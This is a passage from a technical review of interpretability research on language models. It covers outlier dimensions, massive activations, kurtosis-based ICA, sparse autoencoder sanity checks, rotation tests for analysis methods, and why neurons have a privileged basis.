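If replacing the coordinate with its mean did hurt the model, the reason would still be somewhat unclear. The coordinate's deviation from its mean might matter because later layers use it, or because it changes how much normalization shrinks each token. Replacing the coordinate with its mean while still dividing by the original RMS could separate these explanations. If the damage disappeared, the coordinate's variation would matter only through its effect on normalization.

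### A standing preference for common words

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, avoided the normalization problem by studying the activations that go straight into the output matrix. They gave eight models 50,000 passages from Wikipedia and recorded the last-layer vector used to predict the next token. They counted a value as extreme if its magnitude was in the top 1% over all passages and coordinates, and called a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median value was extreme. Most of these coordinates were not outliers in earlier layers, so the findings may not apply to outlier dimensions in middle layers.

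| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy | Accuracy with outliers zeroed | Distinct tokens predicted | Distinct tokens with outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
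| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing as many random coordinates as there were outliers never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In the first five models, removing the outliers lowered accuracy and made the models predict a wider range of tokens and choose common ones less often. When Macocco and colleagues zeroed everything except the 36 outliers in Pythia-12B, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the passages.

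The score, or logit, that a model gives token $w$ is a sum over coordinates, $\sum_i x_iu_{w,i}$, where $u_{w,i}$ is an entry of the output matrix. If $O$ is the set of outlier dimensions, their share of the score is

$$\sum_{i\in O}m_iu_{w,i}+\sum_{i\in O}\delta_iu_{w,i}.$$

The first sum is the same in every context, so it acts as a bonus or penalty for each word. In Pythia-12B this fixed part seems to dominate for common words. When the model predicts "States", the outliers still add about 5 to the score of "the", about as much as when it predicts a common word. A bonus of 5 multiplies a word's odds by about 150 relative to a word with no bonus, so when a rarer word fits the context, the other 5,084 coordinates have to outweigh that bonus. Macocco and colleagues compare the outliers to a constant term.

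So the average carries information about English rather than about the passage. A constant can also carry this kind of information. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that one bias parameter near the output of BERT and GPT-2 makes common words more likely and rare words less likely. Some of Pythia's outliers may come from such a parameter, because 20 of the 39 unusually large offsets in its final LayerNorm fall on outlier dimensions.

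Many of the outliers in Pythia also vary with the frequency of the word the model is about to predict, so this variation isn't just noise. But Macocco and colleagues set the outliers to zero without also testing what happens when they are replaced with their average values, so the results don't show how much of the lost accuracy depends on this variation.

The preference for common words also came before most of the outliers. After 500 training steps, Pythia already predicted words such as "the" and "and" too often, although it had only one outlier dimension and removing it had no effect. Outliers became numerous around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and removing them started to affect predictions. Pythia seems to have learned the preference elsewhere and later moved it into the outlier dimensions.

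Three models differed from the rest. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outliers' contributions to the scores nearly cancel out, and removing them makes little difference. StableLM-12B does need its outliers, but it predicts far fewer distinct words without them.

BERT seems to contradict the main finding, because Puccetti and colleagues found that it predicted common words more often without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and in the definition of an outlier may explain this. Where the outliers are removed probably matters too. Zeroing coordinates in every layer of BERT disrupts its processing of the context, and a model that can't use context does best by guessing common words, which the remaining bias near BERT's output still favors.

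### A coordinate that tracks uncertainty

The deviation is easier to interpret in a small GPT-2-style model. Larry Dial's *Finding the uncertainty vector in GPT2-scale transformers* follows a model with 768 coordinates through 600 training steps. Just before the output matrix, coordinate 275 became strongly negative on most tokens. If the vector pointed entirely in the negative direction of this coordinate, the model would predict each token at roughly its overall frequency in the training text, which is a sensible guess without information from the context.

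Feed-forward units can push the coordinate further down in ambiguous contexts and back up when they detect something specific. Its value therefore depends on the text and indicates how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is. Coordinates 360 and 573 play similar roles at the start of a document and in the middle of a word.

Dial traced the choice of coordinate to chance. The random starting vector for "the" was −3.72 on coordinate 275. Since "the" makes up 3.4% of the training text, this helped pull the coordinate's average down to −0.22, one of the most lopsided in the model. The first training step gave negative output weights on this coordinate to tokens that often follow "the", many of which are common. On the next step, the feed-forward units pushed the coordinate down for 98% of inputs, because this made those tokens more likely. The same loop then repeated for almost every token,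 not just "the".

The loop explains why the signal settled on coordinate 275 rather than another coordinate, but not why it settled on so few. At the start, the average activation is spread over all 768 coordinates, and a rotation-equivariant optimizer would not by itself favour any of them. In Dial's two-coordinate models trained with SGD, the frequency pattern settled on one coordinate only when its starting values were set to 10. So something that treats coordinates separately, such as Adam, probably still helps put the signal on a coordinate, although the signal's meaning comes from word frequency.

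This was a single training run, and the model had no bias in its output layer. Dial notes that such a bias would learn the word frequencies directly and reduce the pressure on the residual stream to store them.

A large activation can also reflect uncertainty without favouring any particular word. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues) describes units that have unusually large weights and change the scale in the final LayerNorm. This shrinks all the word scores and the differences between them, which makes predictions less confident. A test that measures only a unit's direct effect on each word could miss this.

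### Classifying text with one coordinate

One can also try to read information from an outlier dimension rather than remove it. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a film review is positive. They defined an outlier dimension as one with at least five times the average variance, which excludes dimensions whose values are large but constant. They then classified each text by whether its value in the highest-variance dimension was above or below a threshold. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks.

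| Model | Whole model | Highest-variance coordinate | Best single coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| ALBERT | 85.4 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1 | 74.7 | 76.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7 | 75.0 | 81.9 |
| RoBERTa | 88.2 | 71.2 | 87.7 |
| BERT | 83.6 | 69.4 | 82.2 |
| DistilBERT | 80.5 | 63.9 | 76.6 |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2 | 65.8 | 67.6 |

In GPT-2, one outlier dimension classified almost as well as the whole model. In BERT and RoBERTa, the highest-variance dimension did much worse, but another dimension nearly matched the whole model. Dimensions with higher variance generally classified better.

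Fine-tuning could produce this pattern by itself, because it pushes the two classes apart. If the classes are equally common and their averages on a coordinate differ by $D$, this adds $D^2/4$ to that coordinate's variance. So a coordinate that comes to separate the classes is likely to become an outlier under this definition. BERT had 2 outlier dimensions before fine-tuning, and Rudman and colleagues counted 62 afterwards across all tasks and runs.

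GPT-2 provides stronger evidence because its three largest outliers were the same before and after fine-tuning, though the variance of the largest rose from 619 to 3,512. So an existing outlier dimension can carry information about a text after fine-tuning. Testing whether it did so beforehand would require applying the same threshold to the original model.

### Meaningful directions with artificial sizes

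*S2D* takes the middle position that the dominant directions are meaningful but their size is an artifact. The evidence that their size is an artifact is stronger than the evidence that the directions are meaningful.

The method works on the singular values of a weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies different directions. In one layer of SigLIP2, an image model, the three largest singular values accounted for 99% of the most extreme activation, compared with 19% in CLIP, an older model. *S2D* attributes the increase to longer training with AdamW, but the models also differ in training data and objective.

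Fine-tuning with a penalty on the largest singular values cut the maximum activation in that layer from 1,166 to 615. Accuracy on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, stayed at 85.0%. With rounding to 4 bits, accuracy was 73.0% with the penalty and 65.6% without it. In a small language model, the penalty lowered full-precision accuracy on maths problems from 29.2% to 28.2% but raised 8-bit accuracy from 24.0% to 26.2%.

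These results suggest that the model didn't need such large activations. They are less informative about the residual stream, because the measurements come from inside feed-forward blocks. Neither the paper's experiments nor the optimizer studies it cites examine what the dominant directions respond to. The paper's conclusion nonetheless doesn't separate the outliers' size from their function, and calls them "optimization artifacts rather than functionally meaningful features".

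The last-layer outliers that Macocco and colleagues studied fit the middle position better. If we divide one of these coordinates by 10 and multiply its entries in the output matrix by 10, every prediction stays the same, so the preference for common words doesn't depend on the activation being large. Earlier in the network, the activation's size may still matter for the rescaling that Qiu and colleagues describe.

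The optimizer's state may also affect the size of massive activations. Dial informally observed that the published GPT-2 model's massive activation fell from about 3,000 to 1,000 when training resumed with a fresh optimizer. The new training data or learning rate might also explain the drop. Resuming training with and without the original optimizer state would show how much the optimizer contributes.

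## Does high kurtosis pick out meaning or only rarity?

Liu and Han found a readable label for most of the heavy-tailed directions they examined. But a heavy tail by itself shows only that a direction takes extreme values on a small share of tokens, and rare events can be meaningless.

The excess kurtosis of an on-off signal is $1/[p(1-p)]-6$, where $p$ is the fraction of tokens on which the signal is active. The signal's size has no effect. When $p$ is small, the excess kurtosis is about $1/p$, so a signal active on one token in 1,000 has an excess kurtosis of about 1,000, whether it detects legal citations or a glitch in the data.

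Real projections also vary on the other tokens, because every other feature interferes a little. Suppose this background is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $r=\sigma^2/a^2$, where $a$ is the size of the signal when it is active. For small $p$,

$$\text{excess kurtosis}\approx\frac{p}{(p+r)^2}.$$

This is close to $1/p$ as long as $r$ is much smaller than $p$. As $p$ decreases, it peaks at $1/(4r)$ when $p=r$, then falls, because an even rarer signal contributes too little to stand out. So kurtosis rises with rarity only up to a point that depends on how strong the signal is.

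### A sink token after row normalization

Attention sinks are a good test case because their massive activations are rare and nearly constant. Suppose one token in 1,000 is a sink. In the raw activations, the sink's vector is so long that variation among the other tokens hardly matters, and the kurtosis along its direction is close to 1,000.

After Liu and Han's row normalization, which scales every vector to length 1, the sink has a projection of exactly 1 onto its own direction. If the other tokens point in random directions, their projections have a variance of 1/1000. The total variance is about $0.001+0.001=0.002$, and the fourth central moment is about 0.001, nearly all of it from the sink. This gives

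$$\mathrm{Kurt}\approx\frac{0.000999}{0.001998^2}\approx250,$$

or an excess kurtosis of 247. Row normalization has cut the figure by a factor of four, but the sink direction still has very heavy tails.

In this simple model, one sink per 1,000 tokens is the worst case for 1,000 coordinates, because $p=r$. Liu and Han's longest documents had 1,024 tokens. With one sink in each, the same calculation gives a kurtosis of about 190 for GPT-2's 768 coordinates and 490 for Gemma 2 2B's 2,304. The GPT-2 figure is about eight times the median of the components they sampled from that model. The sink would also stand out in their search for components, which used $\log\cosh$. Once rescaled to variance 1, the sink direction in the 1,000-coordinate example has an average $\log\cosh$ of 0.23, well below the Gaussian value of 0.37.

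Real activations don't point in random directions, so these numbers are only a guide. A direct test would be to recompute each component's kurtosis without the first token or any other token that carries a massive activation. In the example, the kurtosis would drop from 250 to 3. Refitting ICA without those tokens would also show whether they had affected other components through the whitening step.

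Sink tokens probably distort only a few components. Those in the same layer have nearly the same normalized vector, so they can't account for heavy tails in hundreds of different directions. SAEs seem to use one or two entries for them. In GPT-2's layer 8, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that the third most frequently active entry always responded to the first token's position, however the SAE had been trained. Its most common value was always between 14.6 and 14.8, as expected from a massive activation that hardly varies with the text. The entry was also active on many other tokens, with no apparent pattern.

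### Spikes from too little data

ICA can also produce heavy-tailed components when the data contain no heavy-tailed source. Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, warned that it generates spike-like signals when there are too few samples or too much noise.

Pointing a direction straight at one of $T$ noise samples in $d$ dimensions adds about $d^2/T$ to its kurtosis. With a million samples the gain is negligible for GPT-2, but for the wider Gemma 2 2B it is 5.3. That is more than the excess kurtosis of 4.3 that Liu and Han report for a Gemma component they labelled as accusations of bad behaviour. Such a component needs its label as evidence, because its kurtosis alone is within the range that noise could produce. (Searching with $\log\cosh$ reduces the risk.)

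Särelä and Vigário describe a more severe problem in data dominated by slow changes, which they argue ICA alone cannot solve. Text may have a similar problem because neighbouring tokens share a topic, so a million tokens provide far fewer than a million independent samples. A direction that responds only to one 1,024-token document is active on about 0.1% of those million tokens, which is rare enough to produce a kurtosis in the hundreds.

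Measuring kurtosis again on new documents would expose both problems, but the sink direction would still have high kurtosis because every document has a first token.

### Heavy tails without learning

The sink calculation also applies to an ordinary word in an untrained network. Suppose every word gets a random vector of length 1 with 1,000 coordinates, and one word makes up a thousandth of the text. That word's tokens project to 1 along its vector, and all other tokens project to small random values. The kurtosis is again about 250. The direction is easy to label because it responds to exactly one word, but it exists without any training.

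In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in SAEs. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of matching mean and variance. They kept the trained embeddings in some versions and randomized them in others. They then trained SAEs on the activations and had a language model describe 100 entries from each SAE. They scored each description by how well a language model could use it to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a passage had activated the entry.

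For the largest model, the scores from trained and randomized networks overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that much of what the descriptions captured was already in the input.

The overall scores did not reflect a difference between the entries in randomized and trained networks. In randomized networks, an entry usually responded to one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, whereas in trained networks, entries became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

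Random layers may also make activations sparser. Heap and colleagues passed sparse data and Gaussian data through a random two-layer network, then trained SAEs on the outputs. The two sets of outputs were about equally easy to describe with a few active entries, even though only one set of inputs was sparse.

Other comparisons have favoured trained networks more clearly. Heap and colleagues cite work by Trenton Bricken and colleagues in which automated scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for randomized versions of their own smallest models. They cite a study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs found much more structure in a trained chess model than in a random one, and point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. When such a concept is not rare, a random network is less likely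 to represent it by accident.

These controls used SAEs, but the word calculation suggests that ICA would also find single-word directions in a random network. In Liu and Han's results, the components with the heaviest tails mostly responded to single words, so they are the weakest evidence that training created the structure. The "gaming language" component in GPT-2 is much better evidence, because random embeddings would place different gaming words along a common direction only by chance.

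### Trained networks with random dictionaries

Another control keeps the trained network but restricts what the SAE can learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The first had its decoder directions fixed at random values, and the second had its encoder directions fixed in the same way. In the third, the decoder directions were trainable, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

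| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

On this evidence, high scores don't show that an SAE has found the directions the model uses. But the 0.8 limit is a loose control, because a direction within it can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point. That is higher than the median match of about 0.43 between Liu and Han's ICA components and SAE features. The versions with completely fixed directions are stricter controls, although each still learned the other half of the SAE.

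Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features. They placed 3,200 features along random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The features' frequencies ranged from 0.0003% to 6.3%. Three of the four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth design recovered 43%.

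A search for high kurtosis would miss the rarest features in this dataset, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions create a lot of interference. If a typical feature strength is 1, $r$ is about 0.2, far above any feature's frequency. The excess kurtosis is then below 1 even for the most common features, and practically zero for the rarest. Rare features have heavy tails only if they are strong enough to rise above the interference.

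### The correlation with interpretability is weak

Cunningham and colleagues measured how kurtosis correlates with the automated interpretability scores of their SAE features. Their paper gives the correlation as 0.24 in the text but 0.15 in the table. For skew, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, the correlation is 0.19 in the text and 0.20 in the table. A kurtosis correlation of 0.24 would account for only about 6% of the variation in scores, and one of 0.15 for about 2%.

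The scoring method may slightly favour heavy-tailed features. GPT-3.5 used a description of each feature to predict its activations on five passages where it was strongly active and five random ones. A heavy-tailed feature's activations differ greatly between the two groups, so a description that only distinguishes the groups can still produce a good correlation. Scores were significantly lower when Cunningham and colleagues used only random passages, though SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives. They report the correlation between score and kurtosis only for the mixed passages.

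However, almost all SAE features are sparse, so this comparison leaves out most of the nearly Gaussian directions that kurtosis should be best at rejecting. In Liu and Han's sample, the nearly Gaussian components were much harder to label than the rest. Kurtosis may be useful for discarding directions with no clear structure, but poor at ranking the others.

A feature's variance was even less informative, and its correlation with the feature's interpretability score was 0.02. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the stored coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions.

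### Meaningful directions with light tails

Kurtosis can also miss features that are often active. In many SAEs, some entries are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. If they were simple on-off signals, their excess kurtosis would be only 5.1 at 10% and negative over most of that range.

Researchers had suspected that these dense entries were by-products of SAE training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the directions of the dense entries from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense entries. When they instead removed the directions of the same number of ordinary entries, the SAE learned dense entries again. The dense entries therefore reflect something in the residual stream.

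Many of the SAE entries come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An entry can't be negative, so it takes two to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also found such pairs, but conjectured that they resulted from failed optimization, with the second entry cancelling spurious activations in the first. The removal experiment is evidence against the directions being artifacts, though it can't show that each pair divides them up correctly.

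Some dense entries track position in the text. In GPT-2, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that the most frequently active entry was stronger later in the context and the second most frequently active was stronger earlier. If a direction's value rose steadily from the first token to the last, its distribution would be flat, with an excess kurtosis of −1.2. Information about position is useful on every token, so there is no reason for it to be sparse.

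Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found several other roles. In early layers, some entries distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the" and "in". In layer 25, about a fifth of the dense entries raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Another group lies in directions that have little direct effect on next-token scores. Removing one of these changed the model's uncertainty about the next token, but holding the RMSNorm scale fixed made that change much smaller. So the direction works largely through normalization, like the rescaling that outlier dimensions may perform.

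The hardest pairs to label are those whose meaning seems to depend on the document. One pair in layer 12 separated casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Pushing the model along either direction of such a pair often moved its continuation towards the matching topic. A language-model judge could tell which topic the continuation matched when it saw examples from the same text, with only 2% to 5% of cases unclear for the best pairs. With examples from other texts, 53% to 80% were unclear. An annotator looking for one fixed label could easily conclude that such a direction means nothing.

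Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain less than half of the dense entries, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. They measured how often entries were active, which doesn't determine their kurtosis. A feature that is zero on 80% of tokens and Gaussian on the rest has an excess kurtosis of 12, but an on-off feature that is active equally often has almost none. Measuring kurtosis across tokens along these directions would show how many of them a search for heavy tails would miss.

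### Does ICA look for independence or sparsity?

Brain researchers had a similar dispute about what ICA finds. They use it to separate patterns of activity in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in thousands of small volumes of the brain. *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* (Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues, 2009) argues that ICA works because the patterns are sparse, whether or not they are independent.

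They simulated two patterns on a grid of 10,000 points, each with one rectangular active region. The regions covered 15% and 20% of the grid and overlapped on 3%, the amount that independence requires. In one version, FastICA and another popular algorithm, InfoMax, both failed to separate the patterns. Moving one region so that the two no longer overlapped made the patterns dependent, but both algorithms then separated them. When the regions covered only 4% and 5% of the grid, the algorithms worked regardless of the overlap.

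An experiment with three volunteers supported the same conclusion. The researchers showed them two flashing wedges and varied the wedges' overlap from session to session. Choosing the overlap that made the brain patterns independent helped little, if at all. Including more of the surrounding brain in the analysis, which made the active areas a smaller share of the total, usually helped more.

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that the simulations had not separated sparsity from kurtosis. They reran the simulations with patterns that were independent in every case and added a case in which almost the whole grid was active. They also tried ICA-EBM, an algorithm that makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the distributions. An error below 0.1 counts as good separation.

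| Active share of the grid | Excess kurtosis of the two patterns | FastICA error | ICA-EBM error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 5% | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 15% and 20% | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 48% and 50% | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Nearly all | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

FastICA did best on the least sparse patterns, which also had the highest kurtosis. These patterns can have high kurtosis because an on-off signal's kurtosis is high when either state is rare. The on-off formula gives the same value for $p$ and $1-p$, so a signal that is on for 99% of tokens has the same kurtosis as one that is on for 1%.

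Low kurtosis can't by itself explain why FastICA failed before one region was moved and succeeded afterward, because the move left each pattern's own distribution unchanged. Calhoun and colleagues ran no new brain experiment for their reply. But the wedge result also fits their account, because shrinking the active share of the data makes a pattern both sparser and heavier-tailed.

For language models, the simulations suggest that FastICA can find features even when they depend on each other. It may have more trouble with features active on about a fifth of tokens, because an on-off feature has zero excess kurtosis at about that frequency. Switching from kurtosis to $\log\cosh$, as Liu and Han did, would barely help, since the average $\log\cosh$ for such a feature is 0.367, almost the same as the Gaussian value of 0.375. ICA-EBM handled comparable cases in the simulations, but its usefulness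 on real activations is harder to predict. Daubechies and colleagues found that a different flexible algorithm performed poorly on fMRI data, while Calhoun and colleagues cite later work in which flexible methods outperformed FastICA. Running a flexible method on Gemma's residual stream and comparing its components with the dense SAE entries would show whether FastICA had missed them.

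## What this changes for interpretability methods

If Adam helps determine which coordinates hold the outliers, an analysis that gives the stored coordinates special treatment may partly reflect the optimizer rather than what the model represents. Analysts can check for this by rotating the activations and rerunning the analysis.

### The rotation test

Start with an analysis that returns directions in the residual stream, such as principal components. Pick a random rotation $Q$, replace every activation $x$ with $Qx$, and repeat the analysis with the same settings. Then multiply each new direction by $Q^\top$ to undo the rotation, and compare the results with the originals. If the activations are the rows of a matrix $X$, and the method $M$ returns its directions as rows, a rotation-equivariant method satisfies

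$$M(XQ^\top)\,Q=M(X),$$

apart from the order and sign of the directions. A similarity score or an accuracy is a single number, so it needs no rotating back.

For an ablation, the analyst edits $Qx$, multiplies the result by $Q^\top$ and runs the rest of the model. Setting coordinate $i$ of $Qx$ to zero removes one randomly chosen direction from $x$. So for coordinate ablations, the test compares removing a coordinate of $x$ with removing a random direction.

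Methods that start from random numbers need a control, because two runs can disagree even without a rotation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose in which two SAEs trained on the same Llama-3-8B activations shared only about 30% of their features. Disagreement after a rotation means little unless it exceeds the disagreement between unrotated runs. A stricter test also rotates the starting weights, so that an equivariant method gives the same answer up to rounding.

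| Method | Same answer after rotation? | Effect of a few large directions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or ablating one residual coordinate | No | Outlier dimensions stand out, and zeroing them rescales the other coordinates |
| Keeping the largest coordinates | No | Outlier dimensions take the top places |
| Cosine similarity | Yes | They can determine nearly the whole score |
| PCA | Yes | They become the first components |
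| ICA | Yes | Whitening equalizes their variance, but sink tokens can still produce a component |
| Linear probe with no penalty, or a penalty on squared weights | Yes | The penalty favours them, because small weights are enough to read them |
| Linear probe limited to a few coordinates, or with a penalty on absolute weights | No | The same, and the choice of coordinates matters too |
| SAE trained with Adam | Yes for the loss, not necessarily for the training | They can silence entries and distort scores |

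A method that fails the test isn't necessarily wrong. Finding the outlier dimensions, for example, requires looking at coordinates. But the result then depends on the basis, so the researcher has to explain why that basis matters.

In the artificial stream with an offset of 30 in one of 1,000 coordinates, keeping each token's ten largest coordinates preserves about 51% of the vector's squared length, but only about 8% after a random rotation. An analyst could mistake the 51% for evidence of a sparse code, although the constant offset supplies nearly all of it.

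Linear probes, which predict a property of the text from $w\cdot x$, can be sensitive to the choice of coordinates, depending on how their weights are penalized. Rotating $w$ along with $x$ preserves the prediction and the sum of squared weights, but not the sum of absolute weights. That sum is 1 for a unit vector along a coordinate axis, but about 25 for a random unit vector in 1,000 dimensions. A penalty on absolute weights therefore pushes a probe towards the stored coordinate axes.

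In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) restricted probes more directly by letting them use only $k$ units at a time. Their probes read neurons rather than residual coordinates, and there is a good reason to treat the individual axes as special for neurons.

### Why neurons are different

A neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward block, and the block applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately. ReLU, for example, sets negative values to zero, so in a block with two hidden units it turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. If we first rotate $(1,-1)$ by 45 degrees, we get $(1.41,0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$ instead of $(1,0)$. The rotation changes what the block computes, and in general no change to the neighbouring weight matrices can compensate.

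The architecture gives neurons a privileged basis, so the symmetry argument for SGD doesn't apply to them. We should expect neurons to differ from random directions even in a model trained without Adam.

Recent work on circuits, which are small sets of components that are enough to produce a particular behaviour, supports this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that handle subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They ranked components by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the highest-ranked and replaced the rest with their average values.

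Neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the output coordinates of the same blocks. With a better way of ranking components, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, which made neuron circuits as sparse as SAE feature circuits.

Arora and colleagues suggest that the nonlinearity explains the advantage of neurons over block outputs. This is plausible, but their comparison changes the number of dimensions as well as the basis, because the output matrix maps 14,336 neurons to 4,096 coordinates. Repeating the circuit search on neuron activations rotated after the nonlinearity would isolate the effect of the basis.

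Neurons are far from a complete solution, though. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used ten million prompts to search the same model for groups of neurons that repeatedly mattered together. After "an", one group of six neurons promotes words that start with a vowel. Removing this group changed the predictions greatly, with a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.99 (zero would mean no change). The divergence was only 0.05 when the researchers instead kept the group and four neurons that matter on a large share of prompts, and removed all the other neurons in those six layers.

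Shilov and colleagues found that groups of up to 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The true share could be higher, because they examined only the last token of each prompt and their search may have missed some groups. Still, most of the cases they tested have no known explanation in terms of a small group of neurons.

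The case for interpreting individual coordinates is much weaker in the residual stream, where Cunningham and colleagues found them no more interpretable than random directions. Neurons are generally a better choice for an analyst who wants to work with individual units.

### Cosine similarity can measure three coordinates out of 768

Researchers often compare two tokens by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Rotation preserves lengths and dot products, so cosine similarity passes the rotation test exactly. It can still be nearly useless. It is a sum over coordinates,

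$$\cos(x,y)=\sum_i\frac{x_iy_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|},$$

and Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributed for random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average similarity was 0.885, and three of the 768 coordinates supplied 97% of it. In one layer of XLNet, another early language model, a single coordinate supplied more than 99%.

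A large constant contribution would raise every similarity by about the same amount, which might do little harm, so Timkey and van Schijndel also checked whether the same pairs of tokens still looked similar without the dominant coordinates. After they removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new similarities could explain only 3% of the variation in the original ones, and after they removed three from GPT-2's last layer, the new similarities could explain 23%.

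These coordinates mattered much less to the models' predictions. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predicted words. Many were strongly activated at full stops or at the first position in the text, where massive activations are also common.

Standardizing each coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, was the most successful repair. Similarities then agreed better with human judgments of word similarity in nearly every layer. The last layers, which had seemed to represent word meaning poorly, did about as well as the middle ones. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the dominant coordinates there also vary a lot from token to token.

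Unlike cosine similarity, standardizing each coordinate depends on the basis. Suppose one of 1,000 coordinates has a standard deviation of 30 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. The large coordinate holds 47% of the variance, and standardizing cuts its share to 0.1%. But a Hadamard rotation beforehand would give every coordinate the same variance. Standardizing would then divide them all by the same number, and the large direction would still hold 47% of the variance.

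Standardizing would therefore work poorly on a model that engineers have rotated for quantization. Subtracting the mean and deleting the first few principal components is an alternative that doesn't depend on the basis. It helped in most layers that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, but not in GPT-2's last layer, no matter how many components they deleted.

### How outliers silence SAE features

A large mean activation can also stop an SAE from using most of its dictionary. Entries whose weights point against the mean may start out unable to respond to any token, and Simon and colleagues call these entries dead. Dead entries become more common as $\gamma=\|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$ rises.

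This mechanism can kill at most about half the entries, because random weights are equally likely to point with or against the mean. Many SAEs also keep only the $k$ strongest responses to each token. These "TopK" SAEs have a second source of dead entries, because an entry can have a positive response and still always lose to the same few competitors. For a dictionary with $n$ entries, Simon and colleagues estimate the total dead share as

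$$\Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),\qquad t_k=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac kn\right),$$

where $\Phi$ and $C\approx4.26$ mean the same as in their formula for permanently silent entries. With $k=64$ and $n=8192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. The formula gives 3% at $\gamma=1$, 97% at $\gamma=8$ and 98% at $\gamma=15$. The limit is 99.2%, when the same 64 entries win on every token.

Across the same 454 model-layer combinations, which cover language, images, proteins and genomes, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the dead share under TopK selection and 0.82 with the share of permanently silent entries. Analysts can compute $\gamma$ in advance, and these correlations make it a good guide to which layers will have many dead entries.

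Since $\gamma$ doesn't depend on the basis, preventing Adam from aligning outliers with coordinates would not help, unless it also made the mean smaller.

Heavy tails across tokens, by contrast, can let some entries respond even though the formula counts them as dead. The formula assumes Gaussian responses, for which the largest value in 100,000 samples is about 4.3 standard deviations from the mean. In layer 29 of the protein model ESM3, where the coordinates had an excess kurtosis of about 1.1 across tokens, the largest response was typically 8 standard deviations from the mean.

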